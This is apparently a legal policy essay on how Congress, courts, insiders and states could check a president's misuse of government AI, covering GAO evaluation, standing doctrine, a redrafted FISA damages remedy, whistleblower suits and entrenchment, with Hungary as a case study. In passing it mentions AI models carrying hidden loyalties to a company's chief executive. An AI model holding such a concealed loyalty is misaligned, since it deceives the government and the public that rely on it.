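Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the obvious home for the AI evaluator that the Foundation for American Innovation proposes. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But in Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let GAO's head determine spending cuts the president had to make, because an official whom Congress can remove can't execute the laws. GAO could therefore test a model and publish the result, but it couldn't order the Pentagon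 to stop using the model.

GAO can sue agencies for records, but not for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A covert AI programme could easily fit that description, so Congress would have to narrow the exception. The president also nominates GAO's head, though from outside suggestions and with the Senate's consent. The last full term ended in December 2025.

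Federal judges keep their posts for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, so a court would be the best-protected kind of watchdog. A court could also stop improper surveillance in advance if Congress required agencies to get its order before using AI to monitor a particular person, much as a special court approves foreign intelligence wiretaps. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still protect judges on courts whose members lack life tenure, such as the Tax Court, so it would be safer to use sitting judges who have it.

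Judges depend on what the government tells them, however. In 2009 Walton, then on the wiretap court, learned that the NSA had been checking thousands of phone numbers against its database without the grounds for suspicion that the court required. He found out only because the Justice Department reported the violation. For several months afterward, he made the agency ask permission for each search. A president can avoid a refusal by never applying for an order, as Bush did after 2001. Courts also decide particular cases, so they can't routinely inspect an agency's systems.

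Congress can require officials to report certain events to its committees. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged that a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible and urgent. The law required the director of national intelligence to send it to Congress within seven days, but the Justice Department advised him that he didn't have to. The inspector general told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed, and the resulting pressure forced its release. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. A single official can expose what an administration tries to hide, but may lose his job for it. The automatic alerts that Forethought proposes would remove that personal risk, as long as they reached Congress without passing through an agency.

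Slaughter lets presidents dismiss officials, but it doesn't cancel the duties Congress assigns to the office. In Kendall v. United States (1838), the Court ordered the postmaster general to pay some mail contractors the full amount that Congress had required, and rejected the idea that the president could excuse him. Court enforcement works best for precise duties, such as publishing an inventory by a certain date, because a court can easily tell whether the official has complied.

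The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies carry out their work. Congress could still require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a majority large enough to include someone from the minority party. For most watchdogs, such rules make dismissals more damaging, because a commission without enough members can't object to anything. Dangerous uses of AI should therefore be banned unless a commission approves them. For example, Congress could ban untested AI agents in arrests until a commission certified the system with votes from both parties. If the president dismissed the opposition's members, the commission couldn't issue the certificate and the ban would stay in place.

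This design looks like the best way to keep some power to block AI systems after Slaughter, because the president can dismiss the members but gains nothing by doing so. However, he could nominate members who belong to the other party in name only, and the Senate could block useful systems by confirming nobody. An agency would also be physically able to switch on a system without a certificate.

The president can't dismiss private auditors because they hold no federal office. In *Slaughter*, Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as bodies that Congress had chartered without giving them executive power. Congress could charter a nonprofit testing institute the same way, provided the president didn't appoint its board. In 1995 the Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government partly because the president chose most of its directors.

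A law could forbid agencies to buy a supplier's models without an audit report from the institute. Giving a private body the final say over purchases would invite a lawsuit, so the law should require a report but not a favourable one. Classified work is a harder problem, because the institute's staff would need security clearances, which the executive grants and can withdraw, and courts rarely second-guess those decisions. Judges and members of Congress don't need clearances, though their staff do.

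The president can't dismiss officials at a state watchdog, but a state can't regulate the federal government. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't even require a federal mail driver to hold a state driving licence. States can, however, regulate the companies that supply federal agencies. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A state could also require developers to report hidden loyalties in their models, which might expose one before a federal agency bought the model. Congress can override such laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

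### The case for a watchdog the president can fire

An independent AI watchdog could abuse its position. An evaluator with deep access to every frontier model would have close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear a president or chief executive could have. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years and used it against political groups he disliked. Every president he served could legally have dismissed him, but several were wary of what his files contained. A watchdog head whom presidents couldn't dismiss might become even more powerful.

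Roberts's argument about elections also has force, because voters can remove a president or punish his party but have no say over a commissioner on a seven-year term. The doctrine's defenders add that it doesn't put a president above the law, since courts can still rule against him and Congress can impeach him.

Elections work much less well against abuse that voters don't know about. Voters punished Republicans over the Iran war in November 2026, but they couldn't have done the same over an AI system that secretly selected the president's opponents for investigation. Elections also won't restrain a president who uses AI to avoid holding them. An office that reports to Congress would help voters judge the president without taking any of his executive power, so it should be acceptable even to people who agree with Slaughter.

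Congress could also make it harder for the evaluator's head to abuse the office as J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI. The evaluator could test models on the supplier's computers without keeping copies, and could record every query in a log open to the leaders of both parties on its oversight committee. Its head could serve one fixed term, and only a vote of Congress could remove them.

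## Who can enforce such a law if federal prosecutors will not?

An evaluator that reports to Congress could reveal that an agency had broken a law on AI, but it couldn't punish anyone, and federal prosecutors answer to the president. A law meant to bind a hostile president therefore needs enforcers he doesn't control, such as the people the law protects, insiders, state governments and judges.

### Why federal criminal law is weak against a president

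A president can dismiss an attorney general who investigates him, and no outsider can force the Justice Department to act. In Linda R.S. v. Richard D. (1973), the Supreme Court held that private citizens have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

A president can also pardon people before anyone charges them, as Ford did for Nixon in 1974. On his first day back in office, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack, and officials who misused AI for a president could hope for clemency too. A plot that relied on AI would have fewer human accomplices, so the president would need to issue fewer pardons. No court has decided whether a president can pardon himself. But pardons cover only federal offences, and they don't cancel a victim's claim for damages.

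The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 1 July 2024 that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for unofficial ones (SCOTUSblog, *Trump v. United States*, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court settled only two specific questions about the charges against Trump, one of which was that he was absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials. A president who told the department to use an AI system to search his opponents' records until it found a crime would probably be immune too.

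In *Trump v. United States*, the Court also barred prosecutors from using immune acts as evidence. Sotomayor (2024) called this "nonsensical" because official acts may be the best proof of what a president knew or intended when he committed a private crime. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the majority opinion, but not that part.

Immunity protects only the president. A later administration could still prosecute the officials who carried out his orders, usually within five years, unless he had pardoned them. A criminal ban may therefore deter officials who doubt they will be pardoned.

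### Proving that the government watched you

Congress can give people a right to sue, but a federal court will hear them only if they have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. This is hard to show when surveillance is secret.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law on the day Congress enacted it, because it let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including people the plaintiffs spoke to for work. Five justices ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they were guessing that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law instead of another method, that the surveillance court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would pick up their own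 conversations. Some had paid to travel abroad and talk in person, but the majority held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. It also held that the plaintiffs would lack standing even if nobody else could sue.

In Clapper v. Amnesty International, the government assured the Supreme Court that criminal defendants would be told about warrantless surveillance used against them and could challenge it. Prosecutors did not start telling defendants until October 2013. By then Snowden had leaked a court order covering a Verizon company's phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that company, so it could prove its records had been collected, while the Clapper plaintiffs could only suspect they were being monitored. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the phone records programme unlawful.

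TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) adds a second obstacle. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report had wrongly flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of criminals. The company had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) explains that standing was limited to the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to potential lenders. A secret AI risk score that sits unused in a government file is similar to the other 6,332 reports, so it probably wouldn't give anyone standing. Someone whose score led to an audit or a search would have standing, but she could sue only if she learned about the score.

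*Standing and Privacy Harms* argues that the Supreme Court has essentially nullified private enforcement of many privacy laws. This is a little too strong, since state courts can ignore the federal standing rule, but Congress normally lets people sue federal agencies only in federal court. FEC v. Akins (1998) offers a more promising approach. Voters had standing in that case because officials had denied them information that a statute entitled them to. Congress could likewise give people a right to ask whether an agency's AI had profiled them, so that a refusal would itself be an injury. Since TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), some judges have also asked what harm the missing information caused, so the statute should specify the harm.

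### Suing federal officers for money

Section 1983 allows suits only against people acting under state authority. Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officers, as Verdict's *The Illinois Bivens Act* (2025) notes. The Supreme Court partly filled the gap in Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents (1971), which let a man sue the narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant.

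The Supreme Court's *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) nearly ended damages suits against federal officers for constitutional violations where Congress has not authorized them. Robert Boule, who ran a bed-and-breakfast on the Canadian border, alleged that a Border Patrol agent threw him to the ground and, when he complained, prompted a tax audit of him. The majority reasoned that courts should not create a right to damages if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to do it, and that national security is such a reason. It also accepted the Border Patrol's internal complaints procedure as an alternative remedy, although Boule had no right to appeal its decision to a court. All nine justices rejected his claim over the audit.

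If an agent who personally triggers a retaliatory audit is safe from such a suit, an official who has an AI system choose the audits is at least as safe. Congress could change this by adding federal officers to Section 1983, and Democrats have introduced bills to do so. Officers would still have qualified immunity, which protects them unless the right they violated was clearly established. Few court rulings deal with AI, so the statute would have to name the forbidden acts precisely. Presidents would remain immune from damages for their official acts under Nixon v. Fitzgerald (1982).

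### A worked example: the wiretapping remedy

FISA already lets victims of illegal surveillance sue. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1810, they can recover at least $10,000, or $1,000 per day if that is more, plus punitive damages and legal fees. In 2024, Congress raised the minimums for Americans to these amounts, which are ten times the previous ones. It also added a reporting rule: if a government employee loses such a case, the head of their agency must report the employee's name to the surveillance court, which keeps a list.

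The remedy's main test began in 2006, when the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity, and two of its lawyers sued over President Bush's warrantless wiretapping. In 2004, while freezing the charity's assets, the government had accidentally given it a top-secret document that may have suggested surveillance of the charity or its lawyers.

The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. According to *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Obama* (2012), the Ninth Circuit excluded the document in 2007, and without it the charity couldn't prove that it had been spied on. The lawyers continued the case with public evidence, such as the FBI's admission that it had used surveillance in its investigation of the charity. In 2010 a trial judge ruled for them. He awarded each lawyer $20,400, which corresponds to 204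 days at the old rate of $100 a day, and about $2.5 million in total for legal fees. He awarded the charity nothing because he counted it as a foreign power or an agent of one.

The appeals court cancelled the award in 2012 because the government can't be sued for money unless Congress clearly consents. Section 1810 allows suits against "any person", but the definition of a person doesn't mention the United States. A 2001 House bill would have given consent, but the drafters replaced that provision the next day with one that allowed only suits over certain misuses of the information. The judges conceded that this might seem "anomalous and even unfair". They also dismissed the claim against the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, because the plaintiffs had made only two brief allegations against him. The plaintiffs couldn't collect from the phone companies either, because Congress had given them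 immunity in 2008.

Raising the damages in 2024 didn't fix this, because Congress left the words "any person" unchanged. Each lawyer's 204 days would now be worth $204,000, but the lawyers would still lose against the government.

The statute would also miss much AI surveillance. The U.S. Code defines electronic surveillance as acquiring the contents of communications or using a device to monitor people, mostly in situations where police would need a warrant. An AI system that built a file on a protester from public posts and records the government already held would acquire nothing new. A redraft would need to change almost every part of the section.

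| Part of the law | Section 1810 today | Redraft for secret AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Illegally intercepting communications, or using or disclosing the results | Using AI to monitor, profile or score a particular person in the US without a court order, whatever the source of the data |
| Who can sue | Targets and others whose communications or activities the surveillance covered, except foreign powers and some of their agents | Anyone the system profiled, once an agency has shared the result or acted on it; the foreign-agent exception applies only if a judge agrees |
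| How they find out | No notice under this section | The agency and its supplier each file a sealed notice with a court, which sends it to the person after a year unless a judge extends the delay |
| Evidence | Whatever survives the state secrets privilege | The system's logs, with a judge reading classified parts in private |
| Defendants | "Any person", but not the United States | The United States by name, officers who acted knowingly, and suppliers that concealed the use |

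In plain words, the core of it might read:

> A person may sue the United States for damages if a federal agency used an AI system to profile them without the court order this act requires, and shared the profile or acted on it. If the agency cannot produce the system's logs, the court shall presume that the agency shared the profile or acted on it. The state secrets privilege does not bar the suit, and the judge shall examine classified evidence in private.

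The last sentence addresses FBI v. Fazaga (2022), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that FISA's existing procedure for private review doesn't displace the state secrets privilege. The government would argue that Congress can't remove the privilege because it rests partly on the Constitution, a question the Court hasn't settled. The presumption about missing logs gives a hostile executive a reason to keep them. To use it, a plaintiff would first need some evidence that the system had profiled her, which she would get from the sealed notice. If the agency never filed one, she would depend on the supplier, which would risk being sued if it also kept quiet.

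Very large damages might lead Congress to cancel the claims, as it did for the phone companies. If an agency illegally profiled 100,000 protesters, the minimum damages would come to $1 billion. A cap for each programme would make the remedy more likely to last. Damages normally come from a Treasury fund, so they have little effect on the agency's budget. Since 2002 agencies have had to repay that fund for discrimination judgments from their own budgets, and an AI law could copy the rule.

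### Orders that protect only the plaintiffs

Damages come years later, so victims will also want a judge to stop the programme. In Trump v. CASA (2025) the Supreme Court limited judges' power to do so. Three trial judges had blocked Trump's order on birthright citizenship for the whole country. Six justices held that judges probably can't do this, because the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts could grant at the time. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but can't extend it to everyone else.

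AI makes such narrow orders easy to comply with. An agency could add the plaintiffs to a list of people its software ignores and keep watching everyone else. Class actions are the main way around this limit. Within two weeks of the ruling, a New Hampshire judge blocked the citizenship order again for a nationwide class of children. The justices also left open whether courts can still set aside unlawful agency rules altogether. Because the ruling interprets a statute, Congress could pass another that lets judges halt an entire AI programme.

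Judges can punish officials for contempt if they disobey a court order. If the Justice Department declines to prosecute, the judge can appoint a private lawyer to do it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton (1987). In 2023 Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh questioned whether such appointments are constitutional. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. Daily fines meant to force compliance are probably more reliable, since a pardon can't cancel them.

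### Insiders who sue or tell Congress

The False Claims Act of 1863 lets private people sue companies that cheat the government. Those who bring these *qui tam* suits can keep up to 30% of the money recovered. If Congress paid only for AI agents that passed a test of legal compliance, an engineer who knew her company had faked the results could sue.

A Florida trial judge ruled in 2024 that such suits are unconstitutional because the people who bring them act as federal officers without being properly appointed. An appeals court unanimously rejected that reasoning in the Zafirov case on 1 September 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that it sent the case back for a ruling on whether the suits take executive power away from the president, an argument that Slaughter probably strengthens. Other challenges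 are pending in two more appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, and Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have voiced similar concerns. The Trump administration has defended the False Claims Act, which isn't surprising, since it brings in money and the president can usually stop a suit he dislikes.

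The government's power to stop whistleblower suits is the bigger weakness for an AI law. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the Justice Department can take over a whistleblower's case under the False Claims Act and have it dismissed. In 2016 it held that a false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay, and that paying while knowing the truth is strong evidence that it didn't matter. A president who wanted lawless AI agents could defeat an engineer's suit by continuing to buy them. The act works against a company that deceives the government, including one that hides its AI's loyalty to its chief executive, but not against a company whose conduct the president knows about and supports.

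Insiders can also go to Congress, whose investigators don't answer to the president. Federal employees have had a statutory right to give Congress information since 1912. The leading case on reprisals is Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015). Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights, and the agency later dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled for him because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. An agency therefore can't silence employees about unclassified AI programmes just by writing a rule.

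MacLean had waited nine years for that ruling. Most federal employees who suffer reprisals must first go to the Office of Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board, and Trump fired the head of the office and a member of the board in early 2025. Intelligence employees have weaker protections and generally can't sue over reprisals. An AI law could let insiders who report illegal uses to the top Republican or Democrat on an intelligence committee take reprisal claims straight to a federal judge. Congress could extend this right to employees of AI suppliers, who may be the only people who see how the system behaves.

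### Cutting off the money

Congress can make a breach expensive without a prosecutor. It often holds back part of an agency's budget until the agency delivers a report. An AI law could likewise release money for an AI programme only after GAO had received the programme's logs. GAO would only confirm delivery, so this should avoid the problem in Bowsher v. Synar, where the head of GAO had to decide on the budget cuts himself.

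Private people have occasionally enforced a spending ban. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Federal prosecutors kept prosecuting growers, who asked the courts to intervene. In United States v. McIntosh (2016) the Ninth Circuit ruled that the department couldn't spend money prosecuting people who had fully complied with state law. The same argument might help a protester whom prosecutors had found through a banned AI system.

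The growers knew about the spending because they were its targets. People who aren't defendants have had less success in court. In 2019 the Supreme Court let Trump spend disputed military funds on the border wall because the groups challenging him probably had no right to sue under the spending law. A funding limit on AI should therefore state who may enforce it. Treasury rules offer another check. An official who certifies an illegal payment may have to repay it personally, though the president's lawyers can tell her that the payment is legal.

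### What states can do

State prosecutors answer to state voters, and the president can't pardon state crimes. In 2025 Trump pardoned allies who had tried to overturn the 2020 election, but the pardons didn't affect state charges. But Georgia's case against Trump and 18 others was dismissed that November, after a court had disqualified the prosecutor who brought it.

Federal officers are immune from state prosecution if federal law authorised what they did and they did no more than was necessary and proper. This defence goes back to In re Neagle (1890), in which the Supreme Court freed David Neagle, a deputy marshal, from state custody. He had shot a man in California who attacked the justice he was guarding. A federal judge usually decides whether the defence applies. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit let Idaho prosecute an FBI sniper who had killed a woman at Ruby Ridge, but a new county prosecutor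 dropped the case.

The immunity is therefore not absolute, although Axios' *States testing limits of ICE, CBP agent immunity* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has suggested it is. The article followed the deaths of two Minneapolis residents. Federal officials shut Minnesota's investigators out of the inquiry into the first death. A state prosecutor pursuing illegal AI surveillance would face the same problem from the start, because all the logs would be on federal computers.

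Several states have tried to fill the gap that Egbert left. *State Created Damages Remedies Against Federal Officials* (Stark 2026) lists California, Maine, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states whose older laws appear to let people sue federal officers over constitutional violations. Illinois passed such a law in 2025, and New York's legislature included one in its 2026–27 budget, according to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that supports these laws. Congress barred most state-law suits against federal employees in 1988, but Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* describes an "overlooked exception" for violations of the Constitution. No court had fully tested the exception when the article appeared.

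The Illinois Bivens Act is vulnerable because it covers only civil immigration enforcement. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Washington (2022) that states may not single out the federal government for worse treatment. The Justice Department sued Illinois in December 2025, alleging discrimination and unlawful regulation of federal officers. Judge David Dugan has refused to dismiss the case, according to Law & Crime's *Trump-appointed judge denies state's attempt to rein in ICE*. He decided only that the federal claims were plausible, though his comments suggest sympathy for them. Protect Democracy's *The Universal Constitutional Remedies Act changes the standards for federal law enforcement* recommends covering officials at every level of government, as New York's law does, which should answer the discrimination claim.

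A state law against AI surveillance should follow the same pattern. It could let residents sue any local, state or federal official who used AI to violate rights that the US Constitution already protects. It couldn't set new standards for federal agencies, such as requiring a state permit for their AI, because of the rule that freed Maryland's mail driver from state licensing. This limit matters a great deal because much AI profiling of public information may not violate the Constitution.

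States have more freedom to regulate AI developers, provided they don't single out federal suppliers, and to refuse to help carry out federal programmes, which Printz v. United States (1997) allows. They can also sue the federal government. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while Illinois's lawsuit continued. That is the closest recent example of a state using the courts to block a president's use of force at home, but the dispute was public, an advantage that a victim of secret AI wouldn't have.

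Congress could override state AI laws, but the president can't do it alone. When the Justice Department sues under his December 2025 order, it still has to show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has been reluctant to override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision discouraging states from regulating AI. Any federal AI law that overrides state laws should say expressly that people can still sue under state law over government abuse.

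### Could Congress revive the independent counsel?

After the Saturday Night Massacre, Congress tried to stop presidents from controlling the prosecutors who investigate them. Under the 1978 law on independent counsels, the attorney general made a preliminary inquiry into alleged crimes by senior officials. Unless he found no reasonable grounds to continue, he had to ask three judges to appoint a prosecutor, whom he could dismiss only for good cause. No court could review a decision not to ask, so the president's own appointee still controlled the first step.

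The Supreme Court upheld the independent counsel law by seven votes to one in Morrison v. Olson (1988), as *A President Unbound* recounts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the counsel was an inferior officer, with limited duties and a superior, and that restricting the president's power to fire the counsel did not stop him from doing his job. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that prosecution is a purely executive power and so belongs entirely to the president. He warned that a prosecutor with one target and no budget limit would keep looking until he found something.

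Both parties came to think Scalia had a point. Lawrence Walsh spent more than six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Republicans accused him of a vendetta. President George H.W. Bush then pardoned six of the people involved, including a former defense secretary awaiting trial. Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton began with Arkansas land investments and ended with Clinton's affair with an intern, and it turned Democrats against the law. Congress let the law expire in 1999. The Bulwark's *The Uncertain Future of Special Counsels* explains that Justice Department regulations replaced it, and the department can rewrite those itself. In 2024 Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed one of the federal cases against Trump, ruling that no statute authorised the special counsel's appointment (ruling published by FindLaw).

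A new statute could answer Cannon's objection, but the current Supreme Court would probably strike down an independent prosecutor's protection from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Slaughter didn't expressly decide whether Congress can protect inferior officers, so Morrison technically survives. But the Slaughter majority treated bringing suits in the government's name as executive power, and Trump v. United States treated control over prosecutions as exclusively the president's.

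Congress could still discourage a president from firing the counsel. It could require the attorney general to explain a dismissal to both parties' leaders within a day, and require a dismissed counsel's evidence to go to the House so that the firing could not suppress it. In 1974 a judge sent the House a grand jury's evidence about Nixon, which helped its impeachment inquiry.

### The objection that private enforcers are partisan

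Unlike Starr and Walsh, who were public officials, private enforcers need not even claim to be neutral. The clearest warning is the Texas Heartbeat Act of 2021, which banned abortion after about six weeks, forbade state officials to enforce the ban, and let almost anyone sue a person who performed or assisted a banned abortion, for at least $10,000 each time. Because no official was in charge of enforcement, clinics had almost nobody they could sue in advance to block the law. In Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson (2021), the Supreme Court left the law in force and dismissed most of the clinics' challenge.

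Clinics largely stopped offering abortions after six weeks, and the number of legal abortions in Texas fell by about half in the first month. Hardly anyone had sued, but the threat of unlimited lawsuits was enough, partly because defendants who won couldn't recover their legal costs. California copied the method in 2022 for sellers of illegal guns. In December 2022, a Texas judge dismissed one of the few abortion suits because the man who brought it had suffered no harm.

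An AI law with the same design would invite activists to sue officials merely for using a chatbot, and agencies might abandon useful systems to avoid the cost. It would also lose votes from whichever party held the presidency. The False Claims Act also pays private enforcers, but it has kept support in both parties for decades, probably because its suits recover public money and the government can end bad ones. An AI law couldn't rely on the government to end bad suits, because the government would be the defendant.

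If private plaintiffs enforce the law, judges would have to screen cases in place of prosecutors. Only people affected by the AI system should be able to sue, which federal standing rules mostly require already. Courts should grant only one award per violation and make plaintiffs who file frivolous claims pay the other side's costs. Some plaintiffs would still have partisan motives, but these are partly useful because a president's opponents have the strongest reason to look for abuse. For example, conservative groups used freedom of information lawsuits against the Biden administration, and liberal groups use them against the Trump administration.

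## Can protections be written so that they are hard to undo?

A right to sue over AI surveillance lasts only as long as the statute that creates it. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, so that a hostile president's party can't repeal it after doing well in an election. Lawmakers have tried to entrench rules through constitutions, supermajority requirements and legislative procedure, and some laws have survived because powerful groups came to depend on them. All of these methods can also protect bad rules.

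### Amending the Constitution

Once Congress has proposed an amendment to the US Constitution, 38 of the 50 states have to ratify it. The 13 least populous states, with under 5% of the population, could block an amendment. Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 amendments since 1789, and the states have ratified 27. The last one ratified within a few years of being proposed was the Twenty-sixth, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. The states ratified the Twenty-seventh in 1992, but it had been pending since 1789.

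Proposing a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress, the same share as a veto override, so a coalition that could pass an AI law over the president's veto could also propose an amendment. Ratification then takes 38 states, and neither party controls anywhere near that many legislatures, so an amendment would need wide support in both parties.

Even a ratified amendment would depend on how judges, and ultimately the Supreme Court, interpreted it. Amendments tend to be short and general, and a ban on using AI "to subvert the constitutional order" would have all the problems of the two-sentence coup ban.

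### Can one Congress bind the next?

Congress could add a clause to an AI statute requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it, but under current doctrine the clause would have no legal force. The Supreme Court has held since Fletcher v. Peck (1810) that one legislature can't limit the powers of the next, so a later Congress could repeal the statute, including the clause, by the ordinary procedure.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that the courts should discard the principle that one legislature cannot bind its successors. Legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing long contracts and appointing judges for life. In United States v. Winstar (1996), for example, the government had to pay damages to savings banks because Congress had changed rules that officials had promised them. A later Congress may break such a promise, but it has to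 pay. Posner and Vermeule thought an entrenched statute would do no worse kind of harm than these commitments.

Roberts and Chemerinsky's *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) is a reply defending the traditional rule. The rule's defenders argue that the Constitution lays down one procedure for making laws, which a statute can't alter, and that voters in one year have no better claim to rule than voters four years later. According to Gilbert's *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (2019), people can rely on entrenched law because it is predictable, but it frustrates democratic majorities.

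For government AI, the traditional rule against entrenchment looks safer. If a bare majority could entrench a statute, the president's party could pass a law giving the president control of the most capable models and require a two-thirds vote to repeal it. Requiring the same supermajority to pass an entrenched law as to repeal it would be fairer, but Hungary's experience shows that this isn't enough either.

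Congress can still make it harder to undo a protection without saying so. After the attacks of September 2001, the Justice Department argued that the authorisation to use force against the attackers had implicitly allowed wiretaps outside FISA, the 1978 surveillance law. Congress responded in 2008 by writing into FISA that another statute could authorise such wiretaps only if it did so expressly. An AI law could similarly provide that no other statute permits AI monitoring of protected activities unless it names the ban. A later Congress could ignore the clause, but the president's lawyers would find it harder to argue that a vaguely worded emergency law allowed the monitoring.

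Congress could also protect these laws through its own procedural rules. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) gives the example of a law to move the national capital. The two chambers could adopt rules that limit when such a bill can be introduced, require hearings first, or require a supermajority at some stages. The president has no say in these rules, which makes them attractive here. For example, if a defense bill included a provision weakening the AI limits, the Senate could let any member object to that provision and require 60 votes to keep it. Supporters would then have to defend the provision separately from the rest of the bill.

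A chamber of Congress can change or waive its own rules. In 1995 the House began requiring three-fifths of votes for any increase in income tax rates, then waived the requirement several times. A rule of this kind would protect better against a change that few members had noticed than against one backed by a determined majority.

### Laws that gather defenders

Some ordinary statutes are harder to repeal than their legal rank suggests. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment. Politicians pass policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, and the changed balance of power then protects those policies. They also discuss transferring decisions to judges, agencies or international bodies. Courts and scholars scrutinize formal entrenchment, such as supermajority clauses, but mostly ignore functional entrenchment,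 even though it can have the same effect.

The Affordable Care Act shows how strong this protection can be. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and they could have repealed much of the health insurance law by simple majority under a special budget procedure. The Senate still rejected the last repeal bill by 51 votes to 49. Millions of people had gained insurance by then, and hospitals and several Republican governors wanted the money to continue. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a broader version of the idea, in which social movements win major statutes and the agencies that carry them out help make them permanent.

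Limits on surveillance have trouble attracting such defenders. A patient knows that she has insurance, but a protester doesn't know that an agency would have compiled a file on her if the law had allowed it. Many people benefit from these limits, but few would notice if they were repealed.

A drafter could make a law harder to repeal by giving it more visible beneficiaries. If agencies had to buy certified AI agents, the companies that had paid for certification would resist a repeal that let cheaper, uncertified rivals back in. Groups that used AI logs in lawsuits or journalism would also object, as similar groups have when freedom of information laws were threatened. However, permissive rules also attract defenders, often richer ones. A contractor that sells monitoring software to ten agencies will lobby to keep selling it. This is a strong reason to pass limits before the market grows,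 when fewer suppliers will oppose them.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Hungary is the best recent test of supermajority rules. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to replace the constitution. Fidesz introduced its draft on 14 March 2011, and parliament adopted it on 18 April with only the governing coalition's votes.

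Hungary's new constitution relied heavily on "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Hungary had used a narrower version before, and several other European countries have similar laws. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, counted more than 50 references to cardinal laws in the new constitution. It accepted supermajorities for matters such as judicial guarantees and parliamentary procedure, but objected to them for family policy, taxes and pensions. The Commission warned in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) that elections would become meaningless if a new majority could not change important ordinary policies.

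Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms, including 12 years for Constitutional Court judges. A Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. Gizińska (2026) explains in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* that under these rules, an opposition party that won an ordinary majority would have faced laws it could not change, hostile officials and the threat of a new election.

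No party tested the system until April 2026, when Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, beat Fidesz with 54% of the vote and won 70% of the seats. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Fidesz had turned almost the same vote share into 67.8% of the seats four years earlier. The electoral system that had let Fidesz entrench its laws now let Tisza undo them.

Hungary's parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the constitution on 13 July by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). The amendment removed tax, pensions, farmland sales and other subjects from the list of cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority, and abolished the Budget Council's veto. The government argued that the old list had restricted democratic majorities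 far too broadly. The amendment kept the two-thirds rule for voting rights, the presidency and the Constitutional Court, as Molnár (2026) reported in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments").

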